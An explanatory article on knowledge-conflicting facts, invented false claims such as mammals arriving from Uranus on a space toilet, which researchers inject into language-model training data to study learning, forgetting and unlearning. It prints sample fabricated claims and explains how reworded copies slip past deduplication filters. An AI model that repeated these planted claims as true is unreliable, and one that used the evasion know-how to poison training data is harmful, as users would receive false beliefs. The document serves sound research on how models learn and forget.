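# Knowledge-conflicting facts (KCFs): fabricated claims used to test how language models learn and forget

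## What is a knowledge-conflicting fact?

A knowledge-conflicting fact (KCF) is an invented claim that contradicts common knowledge and that researchers add to the training data of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They do this to see whether the model learns the claim, how long it remembers it, and whether they can make it forget. One KCF is that mammals came from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet, which also killed the dinosaurs.

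Sun, Miller and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that paragraph and four others like it for *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024). They mixed reworded copies of it into a model's training data, then removed the copies and continued training. During training, they tested the model on the paragraph's keywords: "Uranus", "79", "toilet", "epistemic" and "colonists". If the model still predicts a keyword from the text before it, it has retained that part of the claim. The model retained parts of the KCFs after 10,000 further training steps without the copies.

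Sun and colleagues coined the term in the same paper, from a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks). They pronounce the plural "Kifs", so a single one is a "Kif". One can also read the letters as "knowledge counterfactual fact", but "knowledge-conflicting fact" is safer because it avoids the word "counterfactual". The word "fact" is also slightly unfortunate, since every KCF is false, but researchers in this field tend to use it for any statement that a model might store.

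Sun and colleagues define a KCF as a paragraph-length false claim with several associations that contradict common knowledge. An association is a link between a keyword and the words around it, such as the link between the origin of mammals and Uranus. Some of these links conflict with common knowledge more than others. Mammals evolved on Earth and are far older than 79 million years, and most people have heard that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, so "Uranus", "79" and "toilet" each contradict something a reader could look up. "Epistemic" is a very odd adjective for a colonist, but it doesn't contradict any particular fact.

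This definition compares a claim with what people commonly know, which may differ from what a given model has learned. Sun and colleagues did check the model beforehand and found that it predicted none of the keywords correctly and gave them very low probabilities. The keywords were therefore unexpected, but this does not quite show that the model had learned the opposite, because a paragraph of scrambled words would be just as unexpected.

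### How a claim gets into a model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To write text, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The model actually works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the Uranus experiment, the number 79 was two tokens, "7" and "9".

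The probabilities come out of a very large calculation whose adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion of them. Training means changing these numbers so that the model gives higher probability to the text in its training data. The measure of error is the loss, which for a single token is

ℓ = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token with a probability of 0.44 costs 0.82. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand costs 9.2.

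For each parameter, the training program computes how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient, and a gradient update shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ.

Here θ stands for the parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Sun and colleagues mostly used a learning rate of 0.00005 and Adam, a refinement of this rule that also carries over part of the earlier gradients.

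The gradient of the loss helps explain why an outlandish word affects a model. The model computes a raw score for every token before converting the scores to probabilities. The gradient with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. When the model already expected the word, p is close to 1 and the update barely changes the score. When the model gave the word almost no chance, as with "toilet" in a text about the origin of mammals, the gradient is close to its maximum size. But the formula describes only one training step and also applies to scrambled text, so it isn't enough to predict which texts a model will remember.

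Training programs rarely process one text at a time and instead base each update on the average over a group of texts, called a minibatch. With single texts, the weights may fluctuate from one update to the next, according to *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides by Wollowski (2024). Minibatch size matters for KCFs because injection, the placing of a chosen text in the training data at known steps, usually means swapping one text in a minibatch for the fabricated one. Sun and colleagues used minibatches of only two texts in most of their experiments, to save computation, so a KCF made up half of the material behind each update in which it appeared. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar kind of experiment with 2,048 texts per batch, where a single text makes up about a twentieth of one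 percent. Two experiments can therefore present a KCF the same number of times but give it very different shares of each update.

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and picks up most of its knowledge of language and the world. In finetuning, developers train it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Sun and colleagues injected their KCFs during finetuning, mainly while training PaLM-8B, a Google model with eight billion parameters, on Alpaca, a dataset of queries and responses. Chang and colleagues instead resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose developers have published saved copies from partway through training.

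A model stores what it retains from either stage in its parameters, loosely called its weights, and researchers call this stored information parametric knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt, the text a user types in, changes only the context and the network's momentary activity, not the weights. A false claim in the weights can therefore turn up in any later conversation with any user, while one in a prompt affects only the conversation that contains it.

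### From CounterFact to whole paragraphs

Researchers were inserting false statements into language models before anyone had written a KCF. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) wanted to find where a model stores a fact and overwrite it there, which is called model editing. Their method, ROME, calculates a change to one layer's weights that links a subject to a new property, without an ordinary training run.

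To test such a method, Meng and colleagues needed statements that a model did not already rate as likely. Existing tests were too lenient, since the model already rated many of the "new" facts as likely. They therefore compiled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each containing a false statement made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In one, the physicist Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. To make each record, they took a true statement from an existing collection, ParaRel, and replaced its object with another that occurs with the same relation. The resulting statements are false but ordinary, because a person's profession, for example, is only ever replaced with another profession.

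An edit is successful if the model then gives the false object a higher probability than the true one. Meng and colleagues also ran this comparison on unedited models. The false object already had the higher probability in 22.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 16.3% in the larger GPT-J. Even in CounterFact, which was built for this purpose, a false statement does not always conflict with what the model has learned. Researchers have continued to use the dataset, and not only for editing. Guo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Mechanistic Unlearning* to test ways of removing knowledge from a model.

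Sun and colleagues began with CounterFact too. They inserted each of its statements 100 times, at regular intervals, while finetuning PaLM-8B, and the model kept giving the false one-word answers for thousands of steps after the last insertion. However, anyone cleaning the training data could find and delete a sentence repeated word for word 100 times. Paraphrases are much harder to catch, but the experiment didn't show whether a model would remember them equally well.

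To test that, they needed claims with enough detail to reword, and a statement with a single association has very little. So they wrote the five KCFs, each two sentences long with four or five keywords, and generated at least 200 versions of each. They named the collection Outlandish. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different and much larger collection of 1,320 texts, which range from plain true statements to random strings of words.

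KCFs differ from CounterFact statements in plausibility as well as length. Pierre Curie could have been a doctor, but the claim about the space toilet is obviously false. If a model treats the two kinds of text differently, the cause could be the number of associations, the strangeness of the content, or both.

### What a KCF is not

Some fabricated facts are new but contradict nothing. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes a dataset of short biographies of people who do not exist, with birth dates, universities and employers. A model that has not yet trained on these biographies has no stored knowledge for them to contradict. Chang and colleagues also aimed to avoid contradictions by using passages about fictional but realistic entities. They tracked how the probability of each new fact rose after the model trained on it and then fell again. One of their passages describes the fortieth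 government of Mars and the reforms of its leader, Zorgon. Since Mars has no government, a strict reader could say that this passage also conflicts with common knowledge. The difference between new and conflicting facts is one of degree, and researchers in this field draw the line in different places.

Papers also use the word "conflict" in different ways. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, 1,000 of the invented people have "knowledge-conflicting" biographies, meaning that the training data contains incompatible details about the same person. Neither set of details contradicts common knowledge. *SI-FACT* (2025) divides knowledge conflicts into three kinds: between the prompt and the weights, between different passages in the prompt, and within the weights themselves. A KCF is closest to a conflict within the weights, because both the claim and the ordinary knowledge it contradicts have shaped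 those weights.

Much of the research on knowledge conflict is about false claims in the prompt. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) takes a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and expands it into a credible passage, which may look like an encyclopedia article or a professional report. The model receives this passage together with a task, and the experiment records whether it follows the passage, disputes it or otherwise shows signs of having recognised the conflict. This tests how the model weighs a claim in its prompt against its stored knowledge. A KCF experiment could use the same passage, but the model would train on it before the test, perhaps thousands of steps earlier, and the test prompt would contain only the text that leads up to a keyword.

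Counterfactual conditionals are sentences of the form "if X had happened, Y would have followed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot." Someone who says this isn't claiming that cats talk. The "if" part can also be true. For example, a doctor might say that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now, as evidence that Jones did take it.

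Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether language models can follow such sentences. One item supposes that cats were vegetarians and then asks whether families would feed them fish or cabbages. On the larger of two test sets, GPT-3 preferred the answer that fit the supposition, such as cabbages, in 71.3% of items, against 2.5% when the text stated the real-world fact, such as that cats are carnivores. Li and colleagues then added the words "In reality" after the supposition, which makes fish the right answer again. GPT-3's preference for answers like cabbages fell to 28.0%, but GPT-2's hardly changed, from 53.7% to 51.9%. GPT-2 was apparently responding to the mere presence of words like "vegetarians".

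More recent models had trouble with a harder version. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France while still using the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. On questions about cause and effect, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 90% or better when the premise agreed with ordinary knowledge, but about 50%, no better than guessing, when it contradicted that knowledge. Finetuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised the lower score only slightly.

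A model passes these tests if it adopts a false premise for one question without changing its stored knowledge. A KCF instead presents its claim as true. All five begin by saying that something "has been newly discovered" or "recently discovered", and the experiment tests whether the claim stays in the model's weights afterwards. The difference between a KCF and a counterfactual premise is easy to miss because Meng and colleagues also call the statements in CounterFact "counterfactuals", although "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" is an unconditional assertion.

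## Why use invented claims instead of real facts?

Suppose a researcher trains a model on an article about praziquantel, a drug for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. When asked how to treat the disease, the model names praziquantel. It may have learned this from the article, learned it from a medical page during pretraining, or guessed, and the answer would look the same in each case.

Searching the pretraining data rarely settles whether a model already knows a fact. Outside researchers often can't access the data, and even with full access it is hard to estimate how common a fact is in a modern training corpus, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026). Questioning the model before training helps, but *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) points out that a wrong answer doesn't prove the knowledge is missing from the parameters. Real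 facts also go out of date, and names can be ambiguous, as *MixSD* (2026) notes.

Researchers can avoid most of this by making the fact up. One of the training sentences in *The Future of Facts* is "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". Neither the disease nor the cure exists, so a model that gives this answer almost certainly learned it from the experiment. Sun and colleagues also chose false and somewhat outlandish claims so that they could tell unambiguously whether the model had remembered or forgotten them.

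### What before-and-after scores can show

In this made-up example, a researcher asks a model each question 100 times, before and after training it on texts that contain both answers.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What cures schistosomiasis? (praziquantel) | 40 | 90 |
| What cures Blue Striped Axzazari? (Hoibalbali) | 0 | 50 |

Both scores rise by 50. For the invented disease, the new text explains almost all of the rise, because the model had a negligible chance of guessing "Hoibalbali". The rise for the real disease is harder to interpret because the model already had the fact in some form. Training may have strengthened that fact, or may only have taught the model to reply with the name of a drug instead of general advice. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats performance on well-known facts the second way, as adaptation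 to the task format. Even a starting score of 0 for the real fact would leave some doubt, because the model might have known the answer without producing it.

Now suppose the researcher trains the model further on unrelated text, and the scores fall to 40 for the real disease and 0 for the invented one. The model can no longer answer the question about the invented disease. The score for the real disease is back where it started, but the model may have lost exactly what it had learned from the new text, or it may have lost some of its older knowledge and kept some of the new.

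Guessing matters more in multiple-choice tests. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (a − g)/(1 − g).

It is safer to measure g than to assume it equals the rate for blind guessing, because wrong options are often easy to rule out. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on invented documents, and the model chose correctly about 31% of the time before it had seen any of them. Blind guessing among four options would give 25%. An accuracy of 55% would mean that the model had learned 40% of the answers if g were 25%, but only 35% if g were 31%.

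Some words are easy to predict from grammar and context alone, so a model can get them right without knowing the fact being tested. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses invented biographies in which a model can predict certain tokens only if it has learned about the person. The score on those tokens measures knowledge separately from general language skill.

Inventing facts also lets researchers control how often and when the model sees them. Chang and colleagues inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or rephrased each time. Because they measured the model's predictions at every step, they could match each jump in probability to the insertion just before it. A real fact might also have appeared in the ordinary training data at unknown times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a more elaborate version with four of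 the same fictional texts. While a one-billion-parameter model was being pretrained, a control program repeatedly checked how well the model had learned the texts and adjusted the number of reworded copies until learning reached a chosen level.

Finally, a researcher who invents a claim can write control texts to go with it. Sun and colleagues gave each KCF a mundane version, which uses the same keywords but fits common knowledge. In the mundane version of the Uranus claim, mammals come from Earth, and the toilet is on a spaceship that someone might take to see how far away Uranus is. They also made a jumbled version, which keeps the KCF's opening phrase and scrambles the rest. If a model remembers "toilet" better from the KCF than from the other two, the rarity of the word can't be the whole explanation. A researcher could write similar variants of a real fact, but the model would already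 have been trained on the true version an unknown number of times.

### New claims and conflicting claims

A claim about the invented Blue Striped Axzazari already has most of these advantages without contradicting a known fact. A claim that does contradict one also lets a researcher track what happens to the original answer. For example, a model might complete "mammals originate from the planet" with "Earth" before it is trained to answer "Uranus". If "Uranus" becomes likely after training and the probability of "Earth" falls to nearly zero, the new answer has replaced the old one. If both are likely, the model has learned the new answer and kept the old one.

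Models can learn two contradictory claims without one replacing the other. *Where Knowledge Collides* reports that models trained on two incompatible details about the same invented person gave them almost equal probabilities, on average 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.66 when there was only one detail to learn. However, both details came from the same finetuning data, so the models hadn't learned either one beforehand. A KCF contradicts knowledge from pretraining, which may have appeared in far more text.

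The strength of the old answer therefore affects the result. The gap between the raw scores of two tokens is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose "Uranus" starts with a probability of 0.0001. If "Earth" has a probability of 0.9, training must close a gap of ln(0.9/0.0001), or about 9.1, to make the two words equally likely. If "Earth" has a probability of only 0.09, the gap is 6.8. If the model has no strong preference and its most likely word has a probability of 0.01, the gap is 4.6. A model might fail to adopt a false claim because it learned little from the text, or because it learned a fair amount but the old answer was still more probable.

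Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* that failures of this general kind are common. They finetuned models until the loss stopped improving, then turned the training examples into multiple-choice questions. On average, the models still consistently failed 15.3% of these questions. One of the five causes they identify is conflict with knowledge firmly learned in pretraining. Others include missing background knowledge and contradictions within the new data.

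*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) directly compares new and conflicting facts. GPT-2 and GPT-J models first learned 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more that were either new or contradicted what they had learned. Full finetuning took twice as many passes through the data for the conflicting facts as for the new ones. The conflicting facts also severely damaged the models' memory of the earlier facts, including those unrelated to the contradictions.

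The test items may explain some of the difference in speed. To make a new fact, Clemente and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn a statement about the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language into "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". The answer is in the person's name, which probably makes it easier to learn than an arbitrary replacement. Still, the damage to unrelated facts is a good reason not to treat new and conflicting claims as interchangeable. New claims are simpler for measuring how a model acquires a fact, but studying how false information displaces true information requires conflicting claims.

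A study can use conflicting claims and still measure only one side of the conflict. For example, the keyword scores of Sun and colleagues measure whether "Uranus" remained likely, but not whether the model would still have said that mammals evolved on Earth if asked an ordinary question.

### Checking the model and the claims

The most basic way to check whether a model already knows the facts is to question it before injecting them. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports this test on six models with one to eight billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. The models answered between 3.8% and 6.0% correctly, and the larger ones did no better. For experiments on individual facts, the researchers also discarded any fact the model already got right.

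A second check puts the claim in the prompt. If the model can't answer a question even then, a wrong answer after training is weak evidence that it failed to remember the claim. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) used both checks with 247 invented facts, most of which conflict with world knowledge. One is that Zorvathine, an imaginary metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions cover both the fact and its consequences, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Before training on the facts, the model scored 4% without the relevant fact in its prompt and 91% with it.

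These two figures are the test's floor (4%) and ceiling (91%). A trained model that scored 60% would have made (60 − 4)/(91 − 4), or about 64%, of the possible improvement. The floor is above zero even though Zorvathine doesn't exist, perhaps because some questions contain hints. One asks how the metal responds to cooling "unlike an ordinary metal", so a model could guess that it melts. When a claim conflicts with what a model already knows, the model may understand the claim in its prompt and still dispute it. A low ceiling could therefore result from such disputes as well as from badly written questions.

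Researchers also have to check invented claims, because a made-up name may belong to a real person and a made-up word may mean something in another language. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes screening fictional terms for overlap with the real world and removing words that occur in any natural language. It also separates newly made-up names from established fiction. Claims about Quahog, Rhode Island, the setting of the television series *Family Guy*, are fictional but can't be assumed to be new to a model, because the town probably appears many times in its training data.

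### When nobody knows what the model knows

Uncertainty about a model's knowledge can do practical harm in unlearning, which means changing a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. The researcher supplies a forget set, the data to remove, and usually checks for damage on a retain set, the data to keep. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the forget set doesn't match what the model has learned. This mismatch can arise when someone asks a company to delete their personal details, because they can't see which of those details the model has stored.

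To test this, Kim and colleagues needed a model whose knowledge they could specify exactly, so they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on questions and answers about fictitious authors from a dataset called TOFU. For each of 20 authors, they taught the model ten answers and withheld five others. Then they applied gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training update and makes the chosen answers less likely. One unlearning request covered five of each author's ten learned answers, and the other also included the five withheld answers. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers before unlearning and after 60 steps.

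| Answers | Before | Request with learned answers only | Request with unseen answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors (retain set) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

After the first request, the answers it left out declined about as much as answers about other authors. The model had suffered some general damage, but the forgetting didn't spread to other facts about the same person. Adding the left-out answers to the request hardly improved the intended forgetting and did much more harm to the retain set.

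The gradients help explain the harm. To a first approximation, the update changes the loss on the retain set by η⟨g_F, g_R⟩, the learning rate times the inner product of the forget-set and retain-set gradients. The more the gradients point in the same direction, the more the update damages what the model should keep. Kim and colleagues found much greater overlap between the gradients for unseen answers than for learned ones. The model had no specific memory of the unseen answers to remove, so the update mostly disturbed knowledge that the model used elsewhere.

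Asking a model what it knows is not a reliable way to find out what it was taught. Kim and colleagues tried three ways of building a forget set without the training data. Their own method questions the model repeatedly and drops answers that it doesn't give consistently, but 54% of the facts in the resulting forget set were not among those the model had been taught. The other two methods produced 68% and 91%, and did more damage to the retain set. The researchers could calculate these percentages only because they had the full list of injected facts.

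Their evidence on real people is weaker. For ten public figures, they compared their forget sets with those of an existing benchmark. After gradient ascent, the model's overlap with the correct answers on fill-in-the-blank questions was 0.106 with their sets and 0.109 with the benchmark's, a negligible difference. Their sets had a clearer advantage when they trained the model to decline questions instead, with an overlap of 0.368 on direct questions, against 0.525 for the benchmark's. The experiment with invented authors shows how a bad forget set can cause damage, but not how much damage to expect with real people.

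### Is invented text too artificial?

The main objection to using invented claims is that models learn them differently from real facts. A model normally learns a real fact from many documents, alongside related facts, over a long period of pretraining. It usually learns an invented fact late in training, over a short period and with few related facts. This difference can matter, since *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text lost finetuned invented knowledge much faster under unlearning than pretrained knowledge.

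Some researchers prefer real but obscure facts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces a dataset about subjects such as the Cod Wars and the Krakatoa eruption of 1883, after checking that the model knows them. Such facts make the test more realistic than unconnected fiction does, but researchers have no record of when the model saw them. It is also hard to say what successful forgetting would look like, because nobody has a copy of the same model that never read about Krakatoa. Researchers who inject a fact can save a copy of the model beforehand for comparison. Sorting real facts by how well the model knows them can also mean discarding some. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* uses only facts that the model knew very well or not at all, which leaves out the uncertain cases in between.

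Some of the artificiality comes from the experiment and can be avoided. For example, Chang and colleagues restored the settings of OLMo's original pretraining run, so the training was normal apart from the few invented passages. Varying the wording also helps. The lack of connections to other knowledge is less of a problem for KCFs than for imaginary people, because a KCF about mammals, Earth and the dinosaurs involves subjects that appear often in the model's training data. However, the document about the space toilet still reads unlike most real documents.

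The artificiality of invented texts should affect comparisons less than absolute figures. If two invented texts are equally artificial and a model forgets one sooner, their artificiality doesn't explain the difference. The number of steps before it forgets either one is much less likely to carry over to real facts. For example, that number may depend heavily on how much of the training data is invented. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used invented documents for 5% of their training samples, and they leave open whether such documents would have any observable effect at 0.0005%.

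## How is a set of fabricated facts built?

Sun and colleagues built the 2024 Outlandish set from five KCFs. One is the claim about mammals from Uranus, and the others are about the ocean floor, the brain, clouds and laughter.

### From one claim to 200 texts

A KCF has two sentences. Sun and colleagues gave each one separately to Gemini Advanced, a Google chatbot, and asked for 20 versions with the same meaning. For instance, "It has been newly discovered that mammals originate from the planet Uranus" might become "Scientists have just learned that mammals first came from the planet Uranus". They told Gemini not to use vastly different styles or grammatical structures, so the rewordings are probably mild.

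They then deleted the few exact duplicates and any version that used a keyword more than once. A repeated keyword would make the test too easy, because a model can often predict the second "Uranus" in a text by copying the first. But they ran this check on single sentences, so a keyword can still appear in both halves of a paragraph. In the KCF about laughter, for example, both sentences contain the words "psychic imps".

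Finally, they paired every remaining version of the first sentence with every remaining version of the second. If all 20 versions of each sentence remained, this would give 20 × 20 = 400 paragraphs. They needed at least 200, so 15 versions of one sentence and 14 of the other would be enough, since they make 210 paragraphs.

Pairing produces many texts with little effort, but the texts overlap a lot. Those 210 paragraphs would contain only 29 different sentences. Each version of the first sentence would appear word for word 14 times, and each version of the second 15 times.

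Rewording a claim helps it get past filters that remove exact duplicates. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained with and without such a filter. Among texts that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data, removing exact duplicates reduced the share that the model memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. The filter didn't help with texts that appeared more than about 100 times, possibly because it missed near copies.

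Near copies are common in real data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a search for near copies of duplicated 100-token texts in The Pile, a large public training corpus. Almost 15% of these texts had a near copy that differed in one token, and about 30% had one that differed in at most four. According to *Merlin* (2026), the same research found that a near copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. This figure may be too high for Gemini's rewordings, which change more than four tokens in a hundred.

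A filter that compares whole paragraphs would find no duplicates in the 2024 set, but one that looks for repeated sentences would find many. Sentence-level filters can work well. *Merlin* also cites research in which removing exact repeated strings cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. The 2024 set is therefore harder to filter out than one sentence repeated 200 times, but easier than 200 paragraphs that different people wrote independently.

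### The mundane and jumbled versions

The two controls for each KCF share its keywords. The mundane version controls for the rarity of the words. The jumbled version, which Sun and colleagues produced with Gemini, controls for surprise, because its keywords are also very hard to predict but the text makes no coherent claim that could conflict with anything.

The table compares the three texts about mammals.

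| | KCF | Mundane version | Jumbled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "It has been newly discovered that" | "It is known that" | Same as the KCF |
| Length | 34 words, 2 sentences | 50 words, 3 sentences | 32 words, 2 sentences |
| Uranus | "from the planet Uranus" | "smaller than Uranus", "how far Uranus is" | "space the Uranus Earth" |
| 79 | "came to Earth 79 million years ago" | "earlier than 79 million years ago" | "ago came 79 toilet" |
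| toilet | "riding the space toilet" | "has a single toilet" | "79 toilet killed" |
| epistemic | "the new epistemic colonists" | "epistemically smaller" | "killed epistemic dinosaurs" |
| colonists | "the new epistemic colonists" | "interplanetary colonists" | "new colonists riding" |

The mundane version matches the KCF only loosely. It is almost 50% longer, uses "Uranus" twice, and changes "epistemic" to "epistemically", which is a different string of tokens. It also isn't entirely mundane, since no ordinary text would describe one planet as "epistemically smaller" than another.

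Some of the other mundane versions differ even more from their KCFs. The KCF about the ocean floor has a mundane version about a concert at a theatre, and the one about the brain has a mundane version about sea sponges. The sea sponge version uses "sponge" or "sponges" three times and mentions a "marine multiverse", which doesn't exist. In the KCF about laughter, imps have to swallow "iron", while in its mundane version the word describes a client's strong will. If a model remembers a KCF better than its mundane version, the cause could be the conflict with common knowledge, but it could also be a difference in length, topic or keyword position.

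The jumbled versions match much better in length and vocabulary, but they aren't exact either. The one about mammals is missing "that" and one "the". The one about the ocean floor has an extra "sea" and "floor", and the one about laughter has a slightly different opening phrase. Shuffling the words with a few lines of code would have avoided these errors.

The KCFs and controls may also differ in how many rewordings they had. Sun and colleagues explain how they reworded the KCFs but print only one text for each control, and their rewording instructions mention only the KCFs. If the model saw 200 versions of a KCF but the same mundane text 200 times, the comparison would also be between varied and repeated text.

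Some keywords allow a closer match. A researcher could compare "mammals originate from the planet Uranus" with "the moon Titania orbits the planet Uranus", a true sentence of similar length that also puts the keyword after "the planet". Finding a sensible sentence in which "epistemic" comes just before "colonists" would be much harder.

### The 2025 Outlandish set

Five KCFs are too few to show which features of a text matter. For the 2025 Outlandish set, Sun and colleagues therefore wrote far more texts and gave up most of the rewording. They chose four themes with three keywords each:

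- colours: mauve, vermilion, purple
- places: Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada
- jobs: nutritionist, electrician, teacher
- foods: ramen, haggis, spaghetti

Each of the 12 keywords has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories, for a total of 1,320. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote most of them, each from a list of three nouns ending with the keyword, such as "geyser", "compass" and "haggis". Each text also ends with its keyword, which the model being tested has to predict from the context before it.

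| Category | Content |
|---|---|
| Real facts | True statements about each noun |
| Succinct real facts | The same in short, simple sentences |
| Boring story | Nothing exciting or new |
| Rambling story | Aimless talk about one subject |
| Encyclopedia-style story | An article about an unprecedented discovery |
| Story with lots of characters | As many people and objects as possible |
| Exaggerated story from a friend | A strange claim from a friend's book or trip to another planet |
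| Fantastical story | Nonsense characters and associations |
| Novel context story | A strange claim about a faraway land |
| Story involving falsehood | A matter-of-fact article that contradicts known facts |
| Random story | The words of a fantastical story in random order |

Most of these texts are not KCFs. Sun and colleagues asked for statements contrary to known facts only in the falsehood category, which has 10 × 12 = 120 texts. In one of them, a compass measures the temperature of a geyser, and its needle points to the nearest haggis. Texts in some other categories also make false claims, but they often frame them with a line such as "My friend has recently returned from a trip to a very strange planet", which gives the reader a reason not to believe them.

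The keywords stay the same so that the contexts can be compared. If a model reacts strongly to a false text about vermilion and weakly to a true text about Canada, the cause could be the falsehood, or it could be that "vermilion" is a much rarer word. When 110 texts all end in "vermilion", the word can't be the reason a model reacts differently to two of them. The other 11 keywords show whether a pattern holds for more than one word.

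Fixed keywords also make it possible to use the same tests on many texts. Each theme has a set of test prefixes, which are unfinished sentences about the theme that are unrelated to the trained text. For colours, they include "The color of the sand typically is" and "The color of polluted water is". These prefixes can test a model that has learned a text about vermilion or one about mauve. If "vermilion" becomes a more likely colour for sand after the model learns the vermilion text, that text has affected an unrelated answer. Prefixes from other themes, such as countries or jobs, show whether the effect spreads further.

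The categories often differ in several characteristics at once, although Sun and colleagues describe them as a spectrum along which they changed one at a time. For example, they asked for a reasonable use of the keyword in the true texts and a "really unnatural" one in the false texts, so a difference in results between the two could come from the falsehood or from the unnatural use of the word. Stories with lots of characters also use the keyword unnaturally, which makes them a useful comparison, although their style differs from that of the false texts.

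The 2025 set also has no equivalent of the 200 rewordings. In the standard experiment, Sun and colleagues included one text, word for word, in 20 to 40 consecutive minibatches of eight, and they repeated this separately for each of the 1,320 texts. This is a good way to compare many kinds of text, but it is less informative about a claim that appears in many wordings.

### FictionalQA

Kirchenbauer and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in FictionalQA. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o in four steps to create documents that look like ordinary web pages but describe people and events that don't exist.

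1. It wrote 100 short descriptions of invented events, called seeds. Each prompt included a year and some random words for variety, and told the model to avoid science-fiction topics such as time travel.
2. It expanded each seed into a "fictsheet", a structured outline of the people, events, places, times and reasons involved.
3. It turned each fictsheet into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. This made 1,500 documents.
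4. It wrote five questions about each document, or 7,500 in total.

In one of these invented worlds, a "Ring of Silence Protocol" is tested at Lake Ypsilon, and one of the questions is where the first test took place.

To filter out questions a model could guess, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each question with and without the relevant document. They kept only the questions it failed without the document and removed exact duplicates, which left 3,036 questions, fewer than half of the original set.

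The multiple-choice versions turned out less well. For the wrong options, Kirchenbauer and colleagues pooled the answers to all the questions and had a small Llama model choose those that best matched the correct answer in grammatical form. Some questions are too easy because the wrong options are the wrong kind of thing. One asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", and of the options "Thomas Bright", "tie", "Western and Eastern" and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles", only the first is a person. Other questions are almost impossible to answer reliably because two options are nearly the same, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity". Kirchenbauer and colleagues later released new options written for each question, but their experiments use the old ones.

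For these experiments, they continued training Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of web text and the invented documents, holding back some of the documents for testing. In the event split, the training data left out every document about a third of the events. In the document split, it covered every event but left out some of the documents. In the style splits, it covered every event in four styles and left out the fifth. They also tried training on the fictsheets instead of the documents.

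Models learned least from the fictsheets, even though a fictsheet lists the facts plainly, while a news article or blog post scatters them among other material. The models had memorised most of the fictsheets, with a training loss close to zero, but their multiple-choice accuracy rose less than after training on documents. Accuracy rose most with the document and style splits. Leaving out the news articles or the blog posts made little difference, so the experiments don't show that any one style works best for learning the facts.

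However, the comparison isn't entirely fair to the fictsheets. Training used only about 66 fictsheets but about 1,000 documents, and invented text always made up 5% of the training samples, so the model saw each fictsheet about 15 times as often as each document. The model may have learned less from the fictsheets because they were repeated more often rather than because they were outlines, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues say they didn't separate the two effects.

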